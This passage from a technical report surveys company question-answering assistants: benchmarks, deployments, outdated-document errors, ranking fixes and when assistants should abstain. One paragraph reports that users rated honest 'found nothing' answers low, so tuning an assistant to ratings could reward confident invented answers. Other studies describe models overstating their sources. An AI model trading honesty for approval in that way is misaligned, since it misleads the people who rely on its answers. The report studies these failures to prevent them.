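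This way, a system does not lose points for finding better evidence than the researchers did, but a language model's mistakes can enter the answer key. The public leaderboard uses the original key for every system to keep scores comparable, and the researchers save corrections for later versions. A wrong answer scores zero, and any other answer is scored by the share of required facts it contains.

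The simulated records are still tidier than real ones. Chat threads are longer than usual and stay on topic, without the misunderstandings and interruptions of real conversations. All documents are plain text, so the test does not cover images or complicated tables. Redwood Inference also represents only one kind of company. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025), a smaller test with 39,190 items, also uses simulated records.

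Most of the benchmark's authors work at Onyx, which sells an assistant for company data. Onyx's product ranks first on the *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* website with 72.4%, ahead of OpenClaw with 68.2% and OpenAI's file search with 61.0%. Onyx has published the documents, questions and code, so others can check the results. But a company that designs a test knows better than its competitors what scores well on it, so the ranking is weak evidence about which product would work best on another company's records.

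### What companies do in practice

The interview study gives a less favourable picture than companies' own announcements. It draws on interviews with 13 practitioners between April and June 2025. Twelve rated their systems below level 7 on a common nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning the systems were still prototypes or in development. Most of the systems answered questions in one narrow area, such as human resources documents or support tickets. Two practitioners recommended building a separate assistant for each department or project. This reduces confusion between similar documents and abbreviations, but someone investigating a fault that involves several teams' systems may then need to use several assistants.

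The practitioners rated data protection (8.9 out of 10), answer quality (8.7) and security (8.5) as most important. Most had people check the answers, and only two described automated tests that used AI. The researchers found the companies through their own contacts, mainly in Europe. Many of these systems have probably developed since.

Some large technology companies have had assistants in regular use. Microsoft's assistants for on-call engineers search troubleshooting guides, past incidents and code. *DECO* (Zhu, Demarne and colleagues, 2024), which includes data from early 2025, reports more than 500 monthly users, and *ENCO* (Demarne, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000. In interviews, engineers estimated that the assistant saved them 10 to 20 minutes per incident. Users rated it 3.6 out of five stars on average.

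Zhu and colleagues also used a judge model to grade more than 3,000 messages from January and February 2025. In 23% of cases, the answer had little relevance because the assistant did not search, found the wrong documents or had nothing to find. In only 0.1% of cases, it had relevant documents but gave an answer that they did not support. The exact figures are uncertain, because in a separate test on 54 questions the judge's star ratings had a correlation of only 0.35 with people's. Experts noticed subtle errors that made an answer wrong but still plausible to others. Even so, the gap between 23% and 0.1% is large enough to suggest that Microsoft should improve its documents and search first.

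Users often gave the assistant a low rating for admitting that it had found nothing. Of the lowest-rated answers, 44% had a document problem, and in 93% of those the assistant said that it had found no relevant information. A company that trains or adjusts its assistant to get better ratings could therefore discourage honest answers.

Microsoft fills some of the gaps by having a language model turn records of past incidents into guides with a title, a summary and the steps that solved the problem. Each assistant can typically draw on 3,000 to 30,000 incidents. Employees may mistake an emergency fix that worked once under unusual conditions for an approved procedure. Labeling each guide as a summary of one incident would help. Yahoo chose a smaller, curated collection. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes how the company, with about 2,000 engineers, turned knowledge from code repositories,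 wikis, runbooks and informal channels into 87 sets of instructions for AI agents.

NVIDIA's assistant is available to more than 30,000 employees, and about 800 use it in a given week. In its first three months, users gave 495 answers a thumbs-down. Shukla and colleagues traced 5.3% of these to questions that went to the wrong part of the system. For example, a question about the number of vacation days for employees in Canada went to the part with public holidays instead of the one with company policies. Faulty rewriting, as with RESS, caused another 3.2%. The paper does not count the causes of the remaining complaints, which are more than nine-tenths of the total.

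The first version of Uber's internal assistant did not answer experts' 100-plus test questions about security and privacy rules well enough for a wider launch. Chakraborty, Settles and Raghavendra (2025), in *Enhanced Agentic-RAG*, explain that the policies had tables more than five pages long, which lost their row and column names when software extracted the text. The rules also differed slightly between countries and groups of people, so passages about the wrong group looked almost the same as the right ones. The team improved the extraction and used a language model to choose the most suitable policies before each search. Acceptable answers rose by 27% and incorrect advice fell by 60%, both in relative terms. Without the starting figures, readers cannot tell whether incorrect advice fell from, say, 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%.

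### Checking a cited answer

Bloomberg's trial exposed a further problem besides invented links and citations of the wrong document. Even when a link was right, users had trouble finding the relevant sentence in a long document. Kabra and colleagues solved this with the same check that removed the invented links. For each passage that the model copies out, ordinary code calculates

overlap = five-word runs that also occur in the cited document / all five-word runs in the passage

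If the overlap is above 70%, the code keeps the whole passage; if it is lower, the code keeps only the part that matches. If nothing matches, the code searches the other retrieved documents for the passage, then corrects the link if it finds a match and discards the passage if it doesn't. The larger of the two models tested had given the wrong link in 13.5% of cases. When the user clicks a citation in the answer, the exact text is highlighted in the source.

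With this method, 93% of the larger model's answers cited at least one document that experts had chosen as sufficient to answer the question, compared with 73% when the model was only told to cite its sources. For the smaller model, the share rose from 52% to 77%. The check added about two seconds to a ten-second response time. Bloomberg later gave the system to more than 200 employees, and over five months its helpfulness ratings were 28% better in relative terms than the earlier system's. Kabra and colleagues caution that other changes may have contributed.

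A passage with one wrong number can pass the check despite the 70% threshold. A passage of 24 words contains 20 runs of five words, and changing one word in the middle affects only five of them, so the overlap is still 75%. In a runbook, the wrong number might be the one that identifies the server to shut down. A company can catch such errors by requiring an exact match for numbers, names and commands. The code also does not check whether the final answer represents the passages correctly.

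An assistant can cite its sources correctly and still make claims that they do not support. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that helps an investment fund examine companies it may buy. The assistant answered 121 questions 20 times each. It reproduced the identifiers of its sources correctly in 99% of cases, but human reviewers found that 12% to 20% of sentences, depending on the topic, contained something that did not follow from the cited sources. Almost all the answers included such sentences. The assistant used GPT-4, and current models probably make fewer of these errors.

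An engineer can check a cited answer as follows:

1. Open the source and compare every command, name and number with the answer.
2. Make sure that the source is about the right service and the right environment, since instructions for a test system can do damage in the live one.
3. Look at the date of the source and find out whether anybody has changed the service since.
4. Search for recent incidents or messages that contradict it.
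5. Ask the service's owner before running a command that could delete data or interrupt customers.

During an outage, few people will do all of this. The assistant can make checking quicker by showing the source and its date, as it can with drafts for support workers. For internal records, it can also show the owner's name and any later changes to the service.

### Which source should govern

Suppose the failed payment service is codenamed Heron, and an engineer asks on July 10, "How do I restart this service?" The company has three relevant records.

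| Date | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Runbook | Inform the payments lead, then run "heron restart" |
| June 12 | Chat message | "Pause the queue before restarting Heron, or some customers get charged twice" |
| July 3 | Code change | The restart command now pauses the queue automatically and requires a region, such as "heron restart eu" |

The assistant first has to find out which service the engineer means, because the question does not contain the word "Heron". The incident ticket usually identifies the service, and Microsoft's assistant uses a summary of the ticket to write a better search query. The search will then probably rank the runbook first, since it has a section on restarting Heron. The search may miss the code change if the change has a title such as "Add region option".

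An answer based only on the runbook gives the engineer a command that no longer works. If the assistant adds the chat message, the engineer also pauses the queue by hand, which is no longer necessary, and may forget to restart it. An answer based only on the newest record, the code change, gives the right command but omits the rule about informing the payments lead.

The assistant should base its answer about how the command works on the code that is currently running, because the computer follows that code even if every document describes something else. The running code is not always the newest. If the company does not release the July 3 change until July 15, the old command and the warning about the queue are still correct on July 10. The assistant therefore also needs access to the release records.

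The assistant should follow the runbook on who has to agree to a restart and what else the engineer must do, because the code contains no such rules. The chat message is not authoritative on its own, but it is a useful warning, so the assistant should pass it on unless the problem has been fixed in the running code.

If the change is already live, a good answer would be: "Inform the payments lead, then run 'heron restart eu', replacing 'eu' with the affected region. The command pauses the queue automatically. The runbook still shows the old command." The answer should link to the runbook and the code change. If the assistant cannot find out which version is running, it should explain how the runbook and the code change differ and refer the engineer to Heron's owner. The owner should correct the runbook and check that no archived copy with the old command remains in the search index.

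Companies can automate part of this maintenance. OpenAI's internal data assistant reads the code that produces each data table and updates its description of the table when the code changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six-layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes*. A company could update the commands in its runbooks in the same way, while people still decide when a restart is safe and who must approve it.

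## Preventing answers from outdated or contradictory documents

An assistant may tell a customer that last year's 30-day refund period still applies for any of three reasons, each with a different remedy. The company may not have updated its returns policy document. It may have updated the document but not the search index, which still contains the old text. Or the index may contain both versions, and the search returns the old one.

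If nobody has updated the policy, a better search or language model won't help, because the new rule is not in the company's documents. Only the policy's owner can fix this. The same is true when two current pages contradict each other, for example because the owner changed the returns policy but forgot the FAQ. Contradictions can cost money, as Air Canada found when a tribunal held it responsible for a chatbot answer that contradicted the airline's website. A company can reduce the risk by stating each rule on one page and linking to it from the others.

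### When the index lags behind the documents

Suppose a company has 2,000 help articles, its employees change 10 of them a day, and software rebuilds the search index once a week. A change made just after a rebuild waits seven days to reach the assistant, and one made just before waits hardly at all, so the mean delay is 3.5 days. At a typical moment, the index therefore contains

10 changes a day × 3.5 days = 35 outdated articles

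The number of outdated articles rises from zero after each rebuild to about 70 just before the next one, or slightly fewer if employees change the same article twice in a week. The average of 35 is less than 2% of all articles, but these may cause a larger share of wrong answers because customers often ask about things that have just changed.

Rebuilding the index every night cuts the mean delay to half a day and the average number of outdated articles to 5. If software instead re-indexes each article within 10 minutes of an edit, that average falls below 0.1, so the index is fully up to date most of the time. This also takes less computing, since the software processes 70 changed articles a week instead of all 2,000 every night.

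The software must also remove the old passages when it adds new ones, or the index will contain both versions. Wang and colleagues describe a system at LinkedIn in which each refresh produces a new snapshot of the content, and the search covers only the latest snapshot. Older content drops out of the search at once but remains in storage, so engineers can still reconstruct what the assistant could have found on an earlier day. However, a change has to wait for the next refresh.

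### How an outdated document overturns a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* tests whether models notice and ignore outdated documents, using 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which official guidance or rules changed. Of these, 100 concern law, 87 medicine, 70 the policies of online platforms, and 60 software. Each case includes a question, the current answer, the old answer and a short document supporting each answer.

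They first asked a model the question without any document, and then asked again with the outdated one. An answer counts as poisoned if the model was right the first time and wrong the second. The poisoning rate is

P = (1 / |E|) · Σ 1[ŷ(q, d) ≠ y*]

where E is the set of questions that the model answers correctly without a document, and |E| is their number. For each question q in this set, d is the outdated document, ŷ(q, d) is the model's answer after reading it, and y* is the current answer. The bracket counts as 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Leaving out questions that the model got wrong from the start means that P measures only the harm done by the document.

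On medical questions, a single outdated document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B (16 of 53) and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B (19 of 51). The prompt in these tests just showed the document and its year. When it also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Company assistants usually have a similar instruction to stay within the documents.

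Dropping that instruction is a poor remedy. When the researchers supplied the current medical documents, six open models lost none of their correct answers and corrected at least 97% of their wrong ones. A model asked about a shop's own refund rule can only follow the document or guess, so the company has to keep outdated text away from the model or clearly mark it as outdated.

Larger models were not reliably safer. With the instruction, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers, but only 17% of its correct software answers. GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version) answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It did much better on other subjects, losing 12 of 46 correct answers about law, 2 of 18 about software and 2 of 15 about platform policies. The platform policies are most like a shop's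 rules, but 15 answers are too few to show that the model is safe with them.

The paper tests 12 models besides GPT-5.5, but not all of them in every experiment. All 12 answered medical questions without documents: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and MedGemma. Each did worse on recent reversals than on long-settled ones. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 87% on the recent reversals and 100% on the settled ones. The main poisoning rates come from the Qwen and Llama models, which date from 2024.

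### Why a date is not enough

A document's date shows when somebody wrote it, but not whether it still applies. To separate the two, the researchers took 50 reversals for which official sources give the day the old guidance ended. They showed a model the same old document twice, changing only the date of the question. On one date the guidance was still valid, and on the other it was not. They then calculated

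G = R(valid) − R(outdated)

where R is the share of questions for which the model chose the old answer. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and a model that ignores the dates scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity given in a sentence | End of validity given in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
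| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Even the large models hardly changed their answers when given only dates, but they switched almost every time once the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying. A returns policy dated March 2024 could be valid for years, but a label such as "valid until December 31, 2025" shows exactly when it expires. Today's leading models are more capable than these two and can probably use an expiry date at least as well, if the company has recorded one.

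Asking a model to judge whether a document is outdated works less well. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Its ability to flag outdated documents also did little to protect its answers. In a separate test on 53 questions that it had answered correctly without a document, it gave wrong or unclear answers to 35 after reading an outdated document of the same kind.

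### When old and new text reach the model together

A search often returns both the old and new versions of a rule, since they use nearly the same words. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this with 10,000 questions about facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Every prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last changed, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. A judge model graded each answer as correct, missing or harmful (wrong or misleading).

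The table compares prompts that contained the current passage and two irrelevant ones with prompts that also contained one outdated passage.

| Model | Correct | Correct with outdated passage | Harmful | Harmful with outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

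One outdated passage in the prompt more than tripled the share of harmful answers, even though the prompt always contained the right answer too. Irrelevant passages did far less damage. Raising their number from two to six lowered the larger Llama model's share of correct answers by less than half a percentage point. The models often gave confident wrong answers when the search found only the outdated passage, but tended to respond that they did not know when it found no useful passage.

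Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, did better in a small test on internal documents. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) wrote archived versions of three runbooks, two technical standards and one record of a design decision. Each archived version contradicted the current one on five facts, which gave 30 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 graded Sonnet's answers.

| How the system found documents | Correct answers |
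|---|---|
| By type and topic labels, among approved current documents | 29 of 30 |
| By keyword search, including the archive | 28 of 30 |
| By keyword search, current documents only | 27 of 30 |

Keyword search did worse by one question without the archive than with it. That difference is too small to be meaningful, so the experiment does not show that removing archives raises accuracy. One failure does show how an archive can cause an error. When asked what error format the company's programming interfaces use, the model confidently described the old format because the keyword search had found the archived standard and two unrelated documents. An engineer would probably not notice this error, but would notice another failure, in which the search missed the runbook that defines a serious incident and the model replied that it lacked the information.

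The first author's company develops ContextNest, the software that selected documents by their labels. The basic idea can be applied without ContextNest. A reviewer approves each version of a document before it enters the search index, and drafts and archived versions stay out unless somebody asks for them.

### Sorting by date or removing old versions

The simplest remedy is to favour newer documents in the search ranking. Ouyang and colleagues' search engine lowered a document's score as it aged. The share of searches with an outdated document in the top five fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. A penalty for age can push valid documents out of the results, such as warranty terms that a shop has not changed in three years.

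*Stale-Document Poisoning* tests a milder version that reranks the top four results by

score = 0.5 · cos(d, q) + 0.5 · r(d) + 0.1 · u(d)

Here cos(d, q) is the cosine similarity between the document and the question, and r(d) runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. u(d) is 1 if the document's wording explicitly indicates that one rule replaces another, and 0 otherwise. The index held one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, reranking lowered the poisoning rates of Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in law and medicine, but all four rates stayed above 50%. The effect was small without dates, and when the dates were wrong, the reranker never chose the current document.

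*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) shows that even ranking the current version first may not be enough to prevent outdated answers. The test uses 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. The knowledge base stores each version of a fact as one sentence. Two models, Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, answered questions using the top five search results.

| Method | Current version ranked first | Correct answers without years (Qwen / GLM) | Correct answers with years shown (Qwen / GLM) |
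|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding search | 46.4% | 55.8% / 61.1% | 95.9% / 95.7% |
| Top two results sorted by date | 92.5% | 32.9% / 67.7% | 95.7% / 94.4% |
| Old versions replaced | 97.2% | 97.9% / 97.4% | 97.9% / 97.0% |

Sorting by date doubled the share of searches with the current version on top but made Qwen's answers much worse. The old version was still in the prompt, and Qwen apparently tended to use whichever came later. When Murshed reversed the order of the results, sorting helped Qwen. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar difference between models. Putting the newest passage first raised the larger Llama model's share of correct answers from 83% to 90% but cut that of Qwen2.5 7B from 56% to 42%. A company that relies on order would have to retest it with every new model. Removing the old version avoids the problem because the model can't confuse it with the new one.

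Showing the years worked almost as well as removing old versions, which seems to contradict the finding that dates alone achieve little. The results probably differ because Murshed's models usually had both versions and only needed to pick the later year, while the models in the experiment on validity limits saw only the old document. Ouyang and colleagues' prompts also contained both versions and their dates, and old passages still did harm. But their passages were longer, and the date a page was last edited may have nothing to do with the fact in question.

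Adding dates to the prompt takes little effort and is worth doing. A sample prompt in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) specifies the time for which the answer should hold, labels each document with its date, and instructs the model to ignore values that a later relevant document has replaced. This can only help if the later document is included in the prompt.

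### Recognizing that one document replaces another

To remove an old version, software has to detect that two texts are about the same thing. Murshed's method matched exact names, which worked because every sentence contained the full name. When later sentences used short forms, such as a surname, the share of searches that ranked the current version first fell from 97.2% to 16.9%. When GLM-4.6 grouped the sentences instead, the share was 84.6% with full names and 45.9% with short ones. Company records have the same problem when one document uses "Heron" and another uses "the payment service" for the same system.

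Similarity scores can't reliably identify outdated statements either. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* reports that, in a test on 98 pairs of statements, even the best cut-off for spotting duplicates was right only two-thirds of the time. The paper instead proposes splitting each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Heron", "port" and "8000". If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the software keeps the old one and records when it became valid (valid_from), when it stopped being valid (valid_to) and what replaced it (superseded_by). The search then covers only statements that are still valid.

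When the model had to answer, ordinary RAG gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases, depending on the type of fact. With retired statements removed, this fell to between 0% and 3%. The test came from the software's developer, had only 90 questions, and used a small model. Its sentences also followed simple templates, from which the software could extract the three parts about 97% of the time, compared with about 44% for messier sentences.

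An employee who publishes a new returns policy knows which policy it replaces and can record a link from the old one to the new one. The assistant's software can then follow that link whenever a search finds the old policy, so it often doesn't need to guess which one is current.

A link also helps when the search would miss the new document. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) points out that a notice cancelling a document often uses different words from the document itself. In one of its examples, a search about a security flaw found the original warning, but the note about the fix was not among the first five results, so the system answered that the flaw was still open. Similarly, a shop's page called "Changes to our terms from January" may have few words in common with a question about returning headphones.

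These fields help only if the search uses them. Murshed tested Graphiti, a program that stores facts for AI agents, on 150 facts. Graphiti marked old facts as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its standard search ignored the marks, and the current version of a fact came first in only 34.7% of searches. When Murshed changed the ranking to put valid facts first, that share rose to 83.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

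### Where the newest document is the wrong one

Always using the newest version can fail even when all the documents are genuine, because an old report sometimes arrives late. For example, an employee may upload meeting notes from May after the company changed a rule in June. If the software assumes that the last arrival is current, the notes replace the new rule. Murshed simulated this by having old versions arrive after new ones. When it happened to 10% of the facts, the share of searches with the current version on top fell from 97.2% to 87.5%. When it happened to half of them, the share was 48.6%.

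Replacing a version only if the incoming one has a later date kept the result at 97.2%. But this method depends on correct dates, and its result dropped to 48.8% when Murshed shuffled them. A company can cause similar damage by moving its files to a new system that stamps every document with the day of the move.

The newest document may also describe a rule that has not taken effect yet or one that has already expired. If the shop publishes its 14-day policy in November but applies it only to orders placed from January 1, the newest document is wrong for every order placed in December. A page that extends the refund period for Christmas orders may remain the newest document on refunds long after the offer has ended and the older standard policy applies again.

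Finally, some customers keep their old terms after a policy changes. Suppose a customer ordered headphones on December 28, received them on January 3 and asks for a refund on January 23. The 14-day policy is in force by then, but this order falls under the old 30-day policy, so the customer can have the refund.

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, developed a search method for such cases. It compares the relevant date t with the period from s to e in which a rule applies, and calculates a distance:

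Δ = 0 if t lies between s and e; otherwise Δ = min(|t − s|, |t − e|)

For the order of December 28, the old policy has a distance of 0 and the new one a distance of 4 days. If the software used the date of the question instead, the new policy would have a distance of 0 and the old one 23 days, so the customer would get the wrong answer. The system combines the distance with text similarity, and gives dates more weight when the question mentions one.

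The researchers tested the method on 12,000 computer-generated questions in Korean about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. One example is about students who enrolled before 2021 and still follow the old graduation rules. The table shows ranking scores out of 100, with keyword search as the starting point.

| Method | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 20.9 |
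| Removing documents whose dates do not fit | 16.8 |
| TimelyRAG | 28.2 |
| Removing documents, using the true dates | 33.2 |

Strict filtering did worse than ignoring dates, but it did best when the software had the true dates, so the problem was probably missing or wrong dates rather than the filter itself. A filter discards the right document if its date is missing or wrong, while TimelyRAG only moves it down the list. A company that records the dates of its own rules can use a strict filter for those rules and keep the distance method for older documents with uncertain dates. All the scores are low, and results may differ for real policies because the test used generated ones.

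To tell which rule applies, the assistant also needs details of the customer's case. For a refund, it can get the order date from the order system. If the customer isn't signed in, it can ask for the date or give both rules.

Some companies have to keep several versions of a document searchable for years, for instance when customers use different releases of the same software. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system that records the order of versions and the changes between them, and first identifies which version or change a question is about. On 100 questions about 34 technical documents, it answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. It answered only 60% of the questions about undocumented changes correctly, but the other methods managed at most 10%.

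### A procedure for changing a rule

The shop can prevent most of these errors by treating a rule change as more than an edit to a web page. It keeps a short record for each version of the policy:

| Field | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Refund period | 30 days | 14 days |
| Owner | Returns manager | Returns manager |
| Applies to orders placed from | March 1, 2024 | January 1, 2026 |
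| Applies to orders placed until | December 31, 2025 | No end date |
| Next review | None | July 1, 2026 |
| Replaced by | New policy | None |

When the refund period changes, the steps are as follows:

1. **Owner.** The returns manager approves the new text and looks for other places that state the old rule, such as the list of frequently asked questions, training slides and saved replies. A keyword search for "30 days" will find many of them. If another team owns one of these pages, the manager asks that team to correct it or to link to the policy.
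2. **Effective date.** The manager enters the first day of the new rule and specifies what the date refers to. "From January 1" could mean the day of the order, the delivery or the return request, and each would give some customers a different answer.
3. **Expiry date.** The old policy gets an end date. A rule with no planned end gets a review date instead, and software reminds the owner when it arrives. This is the main protection against documents that nobody has updated.
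4. **Replacement link.** The old record points to the new one. The old policy stays available for orders placed before January 1 until their refund periods have run out, and then leaves the search index. The company keeps a copy in its archive.
5. **Re-indexing on change.** Saving the new policy triggers an update of the index. The software also replaces everything it made from the old text, including summaries, guide pages and stored answers. It then confirms that the search returns the right version for orders on either side of January 1.
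6. **Test question.** The manager writes at least one question whose answer has changed and one whose answer should stay the same. A customer who ordered on January 5 and received the headphones 20 days ago can no longer get a refund, while the customer who ordered on December 28 still can.

The company runs the test questions when it publishes the policy and again on January 1, since an error in the start date may not show before then. If an answer is wrong, support workers handle refund questions until somebody fixes the cause.

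## Handling questions the company's data do not fully answer

Even if a shop keeps all its policies up to date, they won't answer every question. For example, the returns policy covers unused items but has no rule on whether headphones count as unused once the customer has opened the box. The search finds this policy because nothing else matches better, so the assistant has a text on the right subject that doesn't settle the question.

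Models abstain less often when they have documents to read. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without documents but only 52% with them. Part of that drop is good, because the documents often contained the answer. But models also gave many wrong answers when the documents did not contain it. The paper suggests that having any related text makes a model more confident. For example, a model that reads the time limit and wording of a returns policy can easily invent another plausible rule, because it has learned how such texts usually continue.

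### Checking whether the text is sufficient

Joren and colleagues call a text sufficient for a question if somebody could give a plausible, definite answer from the information in it. The reader may combine facts in the text but not add facts from elsewhere. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the text sufficient. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient.

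A text such as last year's page with the 30-day refund period can contain enough information to answer a question and still be wrong. A sufficiency check can therefore find gaps in a knowledge base but not outdated rules.

A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the labelling. It read the question and the text, listed what one would need to know to answer, looked for each item in the text, and then labelled the text sufficient or insufficient. It was right in 93% of 115 difficult cases that people had also labelled. The labelling doesn't require the correct answer, so a company can run it on live questions before the customer sees a reply. If the text is insufficient, the assistant can search again, ask the customer for a missing detail or decline to answer.

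### How often models answered anyway

In 52 of the 115 cases, the text was insufficient. The table shows what five models did with them.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

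All five models are from 2024, so these rates are out of date. GPT-5.4 did better in the small test in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, where it recognized all 20 questions whose answers were missing.

On larger public collections, the leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text provided did not contain enough information. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time, and for others the models had learned the missing fact in training. A company can expect fewer such correct answers, because a shop's rule on opened headphones, for example, is probably not in any training data.

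Since abstaining every time the text is insufficient would throw away those correct answers, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. They used logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several signals into one probability:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a + b · s + g · c)])

Here s is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 if not, c is the model's confidence, and a, b and g come from fitting the formula to graded answers. The assistant abstains when P(wrong) is above a chosen limit. A lower limit makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered.

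On one collection, when Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions, adding the sufficiency label raised its accuracy on those questions by over 5% compared with using confidence alone. The label did not improve accuracy for Gemma 2 on a harder collection, where the model got only 18% of all questions right.

The researchers tried to train a small Mistral model to abstain by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples, with a fifth of the answers replaced by "I don't know". On one collection, its abstention rate instead fell from 12% of questions to 1–2%, while its wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%. The other four-fifths of the examples may have taught it to answer nearly every question.

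### Answering only the parts that the text covers

Customers often ask several things in one message. If the shop's documents cover the refund period and the return address but not returns of opened boxes, a good assistant answers the first two questions and says that it has no information on the third. Labeling the whole message "insufficient" would withhold the two answers that the documents contain.

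*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) grades each part of an answer separately. The test has five questions with three parts each, on subjects such as British visas and university admissions. Each question is paired with six sets of reference material, which makes 30 cases. Three sets cover one part, two cover two parts, and one covers all three. Some sets make it easy to infer too much. For example, one states that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same healthcare rights as the main applicant, but not what those rights are. A model could easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

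Two models answered every case five times, first with a prompt that only introduced the reference material. Mohammadi then added an instruction that began "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the model to say when the material did not cover part of the question.

| Error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | With instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a claim about an uncovered part | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
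| Added an unsupported claim to a covered part | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Left a covered part unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The instruction removed nearly all the invented answers, so every company assistant should have one like it. The zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from only 30 cases, all written by one person, so the model may still sometimes invent an answer. Both models are also small, and the test does not show how today's leading models behave without the instruction.

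Most of the remaining errors were overstatements, where the answer made a stronger claim than the source text. When asked whether job sites allow bots, a model answered with an unqualified "No", although the material said only that many prohibit them. "Most programmes require 6.5" in an English test became "the score needed is 6.5". A text that named consent or a contract as possible legal grounds for handling someone's data became "you need explicit consent". The problem is probably more common than the table shows, because a stronger judge model found unsupported additions in 17% and 19% of the covered parts even with the instruction.

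An assistant makes the same kind of error when it promises store credit that the shop's policy says only "may" be offered. A company can have ordinary code look for words such as "may", "most", "usually" and "up to" in the cited sentence and flag any answer that omits them. This would flag some correct answers, because an answer can express the same limit in other words. The company can also replace "may offer store credit" in the policy with the exact conditions for getting it, so that the assistant is less likely to overstate the offer.

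### When the text names only the category

Some documents contain an answer that is true but too general. For example, a shopper asks which charger fits a particular laptop, but the help page only recommends "one of our 100-watt chargers", and the shop sells six of them. The assistant may pick one of the six, although the text gives no reason to prefer it.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, studied questions that the available data do not fully answer, using 856 multiple-choice questions about drugs and diseases. Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option for not having enough information. One question asks which disease lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the page mentions only hyperlipidemia, the wider family of diseases.

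In the main comparison, three small open models abstained on 45% to 84% of questions when the page mentioned neither the disease nor its family, but on 18% to 55% when it named only the family. Of the answers they did give, 84% to 95% were correct when the page named the exact disease, compared with 45% to 59% when it named only the family.

These groups contained different questions, so the researchers also edited pages to isolate the cause. For 130 questions whose page named the exact disease, they made one version that named only the disease's family and another that left out the sentences mentioning the disease. Neither version contained the answer, but the models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when the page named the family. This is good evidence that a partial answer encourages models to guess.

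Instructing the models to abstain when a page named only a broad category raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages. But it also raised abstention by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact disease, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points. The instruction made the models more cautious in general, but not much better at recognizing when a page named only a category.

The problem may be milder for company assistants, because they usually write free text. When Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 questions without answer options, no model named the exact disease from a page that gave only the family, and between 17.5% and 45% of the answers repeated the family's name. A company assistant's equivalent, "You need one of our 100-watt chargers," is honest but incomplete.

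Looking up the members of the category is a better remedy than abstaining. When the researchers supplied the correct disease family, a medical database produced a list, typically of 14 diseases, that contained the expected answer 98.5% of the time. Finding the right family was harder because a page about a drug mentions several families, and when a model chose the family, the list contained the expected answer only 30% of the time. A shop's catalogue has clearer categories, so the lookup should be easier there. The assistant can list the six chargers with their connectors or ask the shopper which connector the laptop has.

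### Why an instruction to abstain fails when the text is misleading

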